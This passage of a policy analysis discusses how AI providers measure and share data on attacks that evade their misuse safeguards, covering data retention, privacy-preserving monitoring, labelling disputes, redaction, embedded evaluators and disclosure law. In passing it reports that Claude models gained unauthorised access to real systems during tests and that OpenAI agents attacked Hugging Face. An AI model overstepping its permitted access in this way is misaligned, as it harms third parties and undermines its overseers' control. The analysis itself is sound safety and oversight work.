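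Both companies disclosed more than they had to. Newton notes that nobody required OpenAI to publish this level of detail, and Anthropic says it reports its failures partly so that other developers will look for the same gaps. The Next Web, covering the feedback platforms in August 2026, observed that no rival had published anything comparable about its own safeguards, so outsiders can't tell whether an eleven-month gap is unusual in the industry.

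## Obstacles to collecting and sharing attack data

Providers discard some of the evidence that a production evaluation needs almost immediately. Many business customers have contracts for zero data retention, under which the provider does not store their prompts and responses. Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* explains that the provider still analyses each request before discarding it. Real-time classifiers therefore keep working, and they can use the context of a conversation because a program that continues one normally resends the earlier turns. But they can't connect a request with what the same account asked for the day before.

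### Misuse spread over many requests

Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gives an example in Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026). Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software, and in a later conversation asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Either conversation might come from a system administrator, but together they look more like preparation for a break-in. Anthropic's *Data retention practices for Covered Models* mentions a cruder method, in which attackers send hundreds of slight variations of one prompt, hoping one will work.

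A rough calculation shows how much a provider loses by forgetting. Suppose one account in 100,000 belongs to an attacker, and attackers are three times as likely as other users to make certain suspicious requests. If each such request is independent evidence, then after *k* of them

odds that the account is hostile = (1 / 99,999) × 3^*k*.

One request raises the probability that the user is an attacker to 3 in 100,000, which is too low to justify acting. Ten requests raise it to 37%, and twelve to 84%. A system that keeps no record of earlier requests starts again from 1 in 100,000 each time. In practice, evidence accumulates more slowly than these figures suggest because the requests are not independent. For example, an honest security tester might make all twelve in an afternoon.

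On March 29, 2026, Anthropic finished an internal report on how different data retention rules could improve its safeguards. In May it decided not to set itself a public target, saying that it had already begun a major project on retention for certain future models. Under a rule that took effect on June 9, Anthropic keeps prompts and outputs from Fable 5 and other Mythos-class models for 30 days on every platform, even for customers who had zero data retention. By default no employee can read them, but a small group of approved reviewers can open conversations in cases such as an automated flag, and a log that the reviewers cannot alter records each access. Anthropic deletes the data after 30 days unless its systems have flagged them or the law requires it to keep them.

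A 30-day retention period is long enough to connect many sessions but short for an evaluator who wants to replay old traffic. After the eleven-month gap on its feedback platforms, Anthropic could search transcripts from the whole period. With a 30-day limit, it would have had less than a tenth of them.

In its August risk report, quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the rule would be unpopular and would "pose real risks to our business success", especially if competitors did not follow. OpenAI announced within days that it was testing a way to keep zero data retention for its most advanced models.

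### Monitoring that the provider's staff cannot read

Anthropic responded with Enterprise Frontier Safeguards (EFS), which it developed with more than 100 customers. *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* explains that many of them, especially in regulated industries, accepted the security argument for data retention but found it difficult to use models that required it. Until EFS was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and 5.1 with zero data retention, which meant giving up the ability to look across multiple requests from those customers, an ability it had called essential.

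EFS entered public beta in November 2026. It keeps conversations in cloud storage that the customer controls, encrypted with the customer's own keys. Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of this traffic for serious misuse, such as attempts to develop cyber or biological weapons, and for signs of stolen login credentials. When they find a suspicious pattern, they create a "Safety Case" for the customer's security team. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* that these cases contain no prompts or responses, that staff at Anthropic and its cloud partners cannot review the conversations, and that the data do not train models or classifiers. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's managed service, the cloud company runs the safeguards and the data stay within its environment.

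*Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (OpenAI, 2026) describes a similar system, Private Safety Processing, and is more specific about what the provider learns. OpenAI receives the category and severity of each alert and can use them to decide whether to act against the account. It sees the conversation only if the customer chooses to share it, for example in an appeal.

| Arrangement | Where the conversations are | Automated monitoring across requests | Who can read a flagged conversation |
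|---|---|---|---|
| Traditional zero data retention | The provider discards them | No | Nobody at the provider |
| Anthropic's 30-day rule | With the provider or its cloud partner | Yes | A few approved reviewers |
| EFS with all options on | In the customer's cloud storage | Yes | The customer |
| Private Safety Processing | With the customer, or with OpenAI under the customer's keys | Yes | The customer |

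These systems should catch attacks that would go unnoticed under traditional zero data retention, but they help much less with measuring how many attacks still get through. Anthropic's staff cannot audit a sample of unflagged conversations for missed attacks. They learn whether a flag was correct only if the customer tells them, and they cannot train a better classifier on the failures.

Sending a Safety Case to the customer is also a problem if the customer is the attacker. A bank's security team is well placed to investigate an employee or a stolen password, but a front company would learn from the Safety Case that Anthropic's systems had detected it. Anthropic limits EFS to eligible organisations, which presumably reduces this risk. Under OpenAI's design, OpenAI still has enough information to suspend an account.

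Customers could supply some of the missing evidence without revealing any conversations. They could report whether each Safety Case turned out to be real, which would show how often the flags are correct. To estimate how many attacks the system misses, they could let the provider plant known attacks in their traffic, or have their own staff audit unflagged conversations and report only the counts. Neither company's announcement includes such a scheme.

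Privacy contracts are a weaker explanation for the lack of evaluations on consumer products. Anthropic stores its consumer users' conversations, and OpenAI's zero-retention controls do not cover its Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans. Both companies could therefore audit a large amount of live traffic without changing any business contracts.

### What data protection law allows

European law does not forbid such audits. Under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), a company may process personal data for a legitimate interest unless the rights of the people concerned outweigh it, and the regulation's preamble gives fraud prevention and network security as examples. The company must use no more data than its purpose requires and keep it in identifiable form no longer than necessary, but the GDPR sets no general limit in days. Stricter rules apply to some data that conversations may contain,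 such as health information and records of criminal offences.

A business customer's conversations are harder to use. The customer usually decides why and how to process the data, and the AI provider may act only on the customer's instructions, so a provider can't decide alone to turn a hospital's conversations into a research collection. Keeping the data in the customer's cloud helps meet some data protection requirements, but CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* cautions that zero data retention does not resolve all of them.

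Sharing conversations with outsiders is harder still. The GDPR does not apply to truly anonymous data, but deleting names may not be enough to hide who wrote a conversation, because people also mention their employers, colleagues and projects. Thorough editing can also remove the details that made an attack work. If someone persuaded a model by posing as an engineer at a named company, a researcher needs much of that story to understand why the safeguards failed. It is usually safer to let approved researchers analyze the data where it is stored and take away only the totals.

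### Deciding what counts as an attack

An evaluator with every conversation must still decide which ones are attacks. In Houze's example, a burglar and a consultant testing a client's defences could type exactly the same words. Anthropic found the same difficulty in biology, with toxin research that could lead to either medicines or weapons. What separates these cases is the person's intentions and permissions, which may not appear in the text.

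Disagreement about which conversations are attacks can change an evaluation's result more than an improvement in the classifier would. Suppose experts examine 80 suspicious conversations from live traffic. They agree that 40 are attacks and cannot agree about the other 40. The safeguards stopped 36 of the agreed attacks and 10 of the disputed conversations. Recall is 90% (36 of 40) if the disputed conversations are all harmless, but 57.5% (46 of 80) if they are all attacks. A company that excluded the disputed cases without disclosing it would report 90%.

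Providers can collect evidence about a user's intent from outside the conversation. Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* describes a Cyber Verification Program in which security professionals apply for access to functions that the company otherwise restricts, such as searching for vulnerabilities. Membership makes an innocent explanation for a request more likely, but it doesn't establish the intent behind each request, and someone who steals a member's account would also appear to be verified.

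Expert time is another constraint. If two specialists each spend ten minutes on each of 5,000 flagged conversations, together they need about 1,670 hours, which is most of a working year for one person. Few people can do this work, because judging an answer about a pathogen takes someone who knows which step a would-be attacker is missing, and much of the knowledge needed to judge an answer about nuclear weapons is classified.

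A set of confirmed safety failures on biology requests would gather the model's most harmful answers in one place, so a provider has good reason to let only a few people read it. The law restricts other material. For example, OpenAI must report apparent child sexual abuse images, and it keeps flagged images for manual review even for customers with zero data retention.

EFS splits the knowledge needed to review flags between Anthropic and its customers. Customers told Anthropic that their own staff should review flags, because strict rules govern who may see material such as privileged legal documents. Those staff may know whether a colleague had permission to test a server, but few banks employ anyone who could recognise a dangerous biology protocol. Anthropic's specialists could recognise one, but they can't see the conversation.

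Anthropic hopes to have a system by January 1, 2027 that investigates attacks with little or no human involvement, starting with possible cyberattacks on some of its products. This could make labelling much cheaper and expose fewer people to the attack material. It would not settle disputed cases, and if the investigating model makes the same mistakes as the classifiers, its labels will overstate the classifiers' accuracy.

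The best available approach is probably for reviewers to record what they can observe separately from their guess about intent. They can usually agree on what the user asked for, how much the model helped and whether anything supported the user's claim to have permission. An evaluator can then publish two recall figures, one counting disputed cases as harmless and the other counting them as attacks.

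### The case for redaction, and against it

A company that has found and labelled the attacks its safety system missed may still have good reason not to share them. A prompt that got past every layer is a working attack until someone fixes the flaw, and it may also work against other companies' models. Even a general description can help attackers find weaknesses. Anthropic cites this danger and the protection of intellectual property as reasons for redacting its published safety plans.

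Disclosure can also hurt the company. Anthropic's customers lost access to Fable 5 for more than two weeks because of the dispute over Amazon's bypass of the model. A company with that experience will think carefully before voluntarily disclosing another bypass.

Companies usually decide what to redact from their own reports, and readers can't tell whether a redaction hides information useful to attackers or something embarrassing to the company. In its 2025 safeguards report, Anthropic said it had left out proprietary information, material that could help attackers and "preliminary analyses subject to ongoing refinement". The last reason has nothing to do with attackers and could cover unfavourable results. Anthropic also withheld some weaknesses of its internal monitoring from the public version of its August 2026 report.

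Companies could avoid much of the conflict between sharing attack data and helping attackers by publishing statistics first and withholding the prompts. They could report the number of confirmed attacks, the layer that stopped each one and the dates. An outside researcher learns a great deal from the statement that a safeguard missed nine of 52 confirmed cases, but an attacker learns almost nothing useful from it. Companies could release the prompts once they have repaired the flaw and other developers have had time to check their own systems.

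Even when a company publishes rates, outsiders still have to trust its count. One remedy is to let an outside reviewer see the unpublished evidence. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* covers part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report. It draws on a version of the report that included five passages missing from the public one, as well as a draft of an internal review and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR tried to mark every conclusion that rests on nonpublic evidence. Readers still have to trust METR, but METR did not write the report and has less to lose from a bad result. The review concerned AI systems that automate research, not safeguards against misuse.

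### Evaluators inside the company

Reviewing a document does not reveal what its authors failed to look for. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) proposes going beyond document review by using independent evaluators who usually work in a developer's offices and have access to its systems, staff and records much as employees do. Inspectors already work on site in nuclear power, banking and food production.

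In March 2026, METR tested Anthropic's internal monitoring, the first such assessment at an AI developer. In July and August, METR and Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating how its agents came to attack Hugging Face. They could not query the model involved or reach the relevant infrastructure data directly. The incident was so large that they had to leave much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable.

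The chief executives of Anthropic and OpenAI have since promised to host embedded evaluators. On November 16, 2026, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working at OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine human control. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week study of OpenAI's alignment tests. METR will examine a large training run, and Goodfire will study the internal workings of models.

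The publication terms partly address the redaction problem. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including the evidence behind a conclusion, but not merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. It may publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something. The thezvi blog post *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) welcomes the pilots and the choice of evaluators but argues that the pilots fall short of the employee-level access that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised in September.

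For attack data, what an assessment covers matters more than its terms. OpenAI's first assessments cover models during training and internal use, not customers who misuse ChatGPT. Charnock and colleagues likewise recommend starting with internal agents and model alignment. Their list of further applications includes protecting model weights and complying with regulation but not monitoring customer traffic, although they say the list is incomplete.

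An embedded evaluator could plant attacks through ordinary accounts, choose which unflagged conversations the company's reviewers read, and check the published miss rate against the company's records. Charnock and colleagues recommend continuous access and detailed public reports at least every quarter, which would suit safeguards that change every few weeks. Privacy would still limit the work, because an evaluator with the same access as employees could not read conversations that are closed to employees, including traffic under EFS. Anthropic plans to publish a proposal by December 15, 2026 on how governments can support embedded evaluators, including who should pay them and how to protect their independence.

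### Researchers without an invitation

Most researchers will never work inside an AI company. They can attack these companies' public products, but terms of service often restrict this, as they did for Young. A researcher who goes ahead anyway looks just like an attacker to the provider's monitoring, so the company may close the account mid-study. The researcher may also fear a lawsuit.

In 2024, Longpre and colleagues proposed legal and technical safe harbours for people who test a company's systems in good faith and within agreed rules. The legal safe harbour is a promise not to sue them, and the technical one protects their accounts from suspension. Charnock and colleagues note that similar promises already exist in computer security, where the US government's cybersecurity agency recommends that organisations treat good-faith research under their disclosure policies as authorised.

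A technical safe harbour complicates testing a whole layered system, because account bans are one of the layers. If the provider exempts the researcher's account from bans, the researcher can't measure how quickly a real attacker would lose access. The provider could instead let its systems ban the account as usual, record how long that took, and restore the account afterwards.

Anthropic's outside evaluators use zero data retention when they are eligible, so that the company does not store their tests. This privacy setting protects the evaluators' methods, but it also prevents them from testing any safety layer that depends on stored conversations.

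Companies also have reason to be careful about whom they give access to. Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during tests hosted by outside organisations. In *Improving our alignment and security efforts*, Anthropic then asked every organisation that tests unreleased models with reduced cyber safeguards to commit to a set of security practices. Small university groups may find such requirements hard to meet.

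Safe harbours would make independent tests of commercial products much more common, and outsiders could publish failures that a company would prefer to keep quiet. But the attacks in those tests would come from researchers, and outsiders would still lack records of attacks by criminals, which stay with the provider.

### Data that go out of date

Even if a provider overcomes these obstacles and builds a well-labelled collection of real attacks, the system those attacks targeted will soon be replaced. The bounties that Anthropic compared with automated red-teaming spanned three generations of production classifiers in 144 days, or about 48 days per generation if they were evenly spaced.

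Attackers also stop using a technique once a provider blocks it, so collected data fills up with attacks that no longer matter and lacks the ones that replaced them. In Microsoft's email contest, the same text classifier caught a much smaller share of successful attacks from the second phase than from the first, although the phases were at most a few months apart.

Replacing classifiers often makes the scarcity of real attacks a bigger problem. If a provider confirms ten attacks a month and replaces its classifier after 48 days, it will have about 16 attacks with which to evaluate that classifier. If the classifier missed two of them, the measured miss rate is 12.5%, with a 95% interval from about 3.5% to 36%. Waiting for more cases would not narrow this interval, because they would test the new classifier.

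Replaying the collected attacks after each change to the system will still show whether an old weakness has returned. To find new weaknesses, the provider needs fresh attacks, which automated red-teaming can supply quickly. Comparing those with the latest real attacks would show whether the red-teaming still covers the kinds of attacks people are using.

### Companies that see few attacks

A small company that builds a product on someone else's model may never collect enough attacks to learn from. If it handles 20,000 conversations a day and one in 100,000 is an attack, it faces about 73 attacks a year. Over 48 days it would see about ten, and a safeguard with 90% recall would miss about one of them.

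EFS may help such companies detect misuse, but, as Help Net Security notes, they must provide the staff to investigate the alerts. A large bank can give this work to an existing security team, while a company with two engineers may leave the alerts unread.

The obvious solution is for companies to pool their confirmed cases. A hundred companies with five cases each would have 500. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body that Anthropic helped to found, announced plans in 2026 to share information with organisations beyond its members. Banks already have their own organisation, the Analysis and Resilience Center for Systemic Risk, which worked with Anthropic on the design of EFS.

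The same privacy rules also limit what companies could do with Safety Cases. A Safety Case contains no prompts, so another company can't replay it against its own safeguards, though that company may still learn which kinds of misuse are spreading. To make the cases reusable, someone allowed to read the original conversation would have to write a new attack that uses the same technique without the confidential details.

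### What companies must disclose by law

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework and, with each new model, a summary of their catastrophic risk assessments. They must also summarize their assessments of risks from internal use for the state, by default every three months. If they redact a published document, they must describe and justify the redactions as far as the reasons for redacting allow, and keep the unredacted text for five years.

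Developers must report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The narrow definition covers harm from a catastrophic risk, theft of model weights or loss of control that leads to death or injury, and some cases in which a model deceives its developer. The threshold for a catastrophic risk is more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. A jailbreak that defeats every layer but causes no such harm does not qualify, and nothing published about the 2025 espionage campaign suggests it would have qualified either. The reports are exempt from public records requests, but from 2027 the office will publish an annual summary of anonymised, aggregated information.

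The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI comes closer to producing attack data. The code is voluntary, but companies can use it to show that they comply with the EU AI Act. Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI signed it in 2025, and Meta declined. After a serious incident, signatories must report to the European Commission's AI Office within two to 15 days, depending on the harm. Their reports should describe the inputs that led to the harmful output, how the safeguards failed or someone got around them, and any related pattern of near misses. Researchers would learn a great deal from these reports, but companies submit them to regulators in confidence, and only after serious harm such as a death or major damage to property.

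The code also offers independent evaluators a kind of safe harbour. Signatories should give an adequate number of them free access to their models after release, and may not take legal or technical action against those who follow certain conditions. Evaluators can therefore attack the models, but one of the conditions restricts their use of confidential user data, so the safe harbour does not give them access to the provider's logs.

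California, New York and Illinois now have broadly similar frontier AI safety laws, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026). Starting in 2028, Illinois will also require an annual audit by an independent third party to check whether a developer complies with the law, including its duty to publish a safety framework. If that framework promised to measure missed attacks on live traffic, the auditor could ask to see the results.
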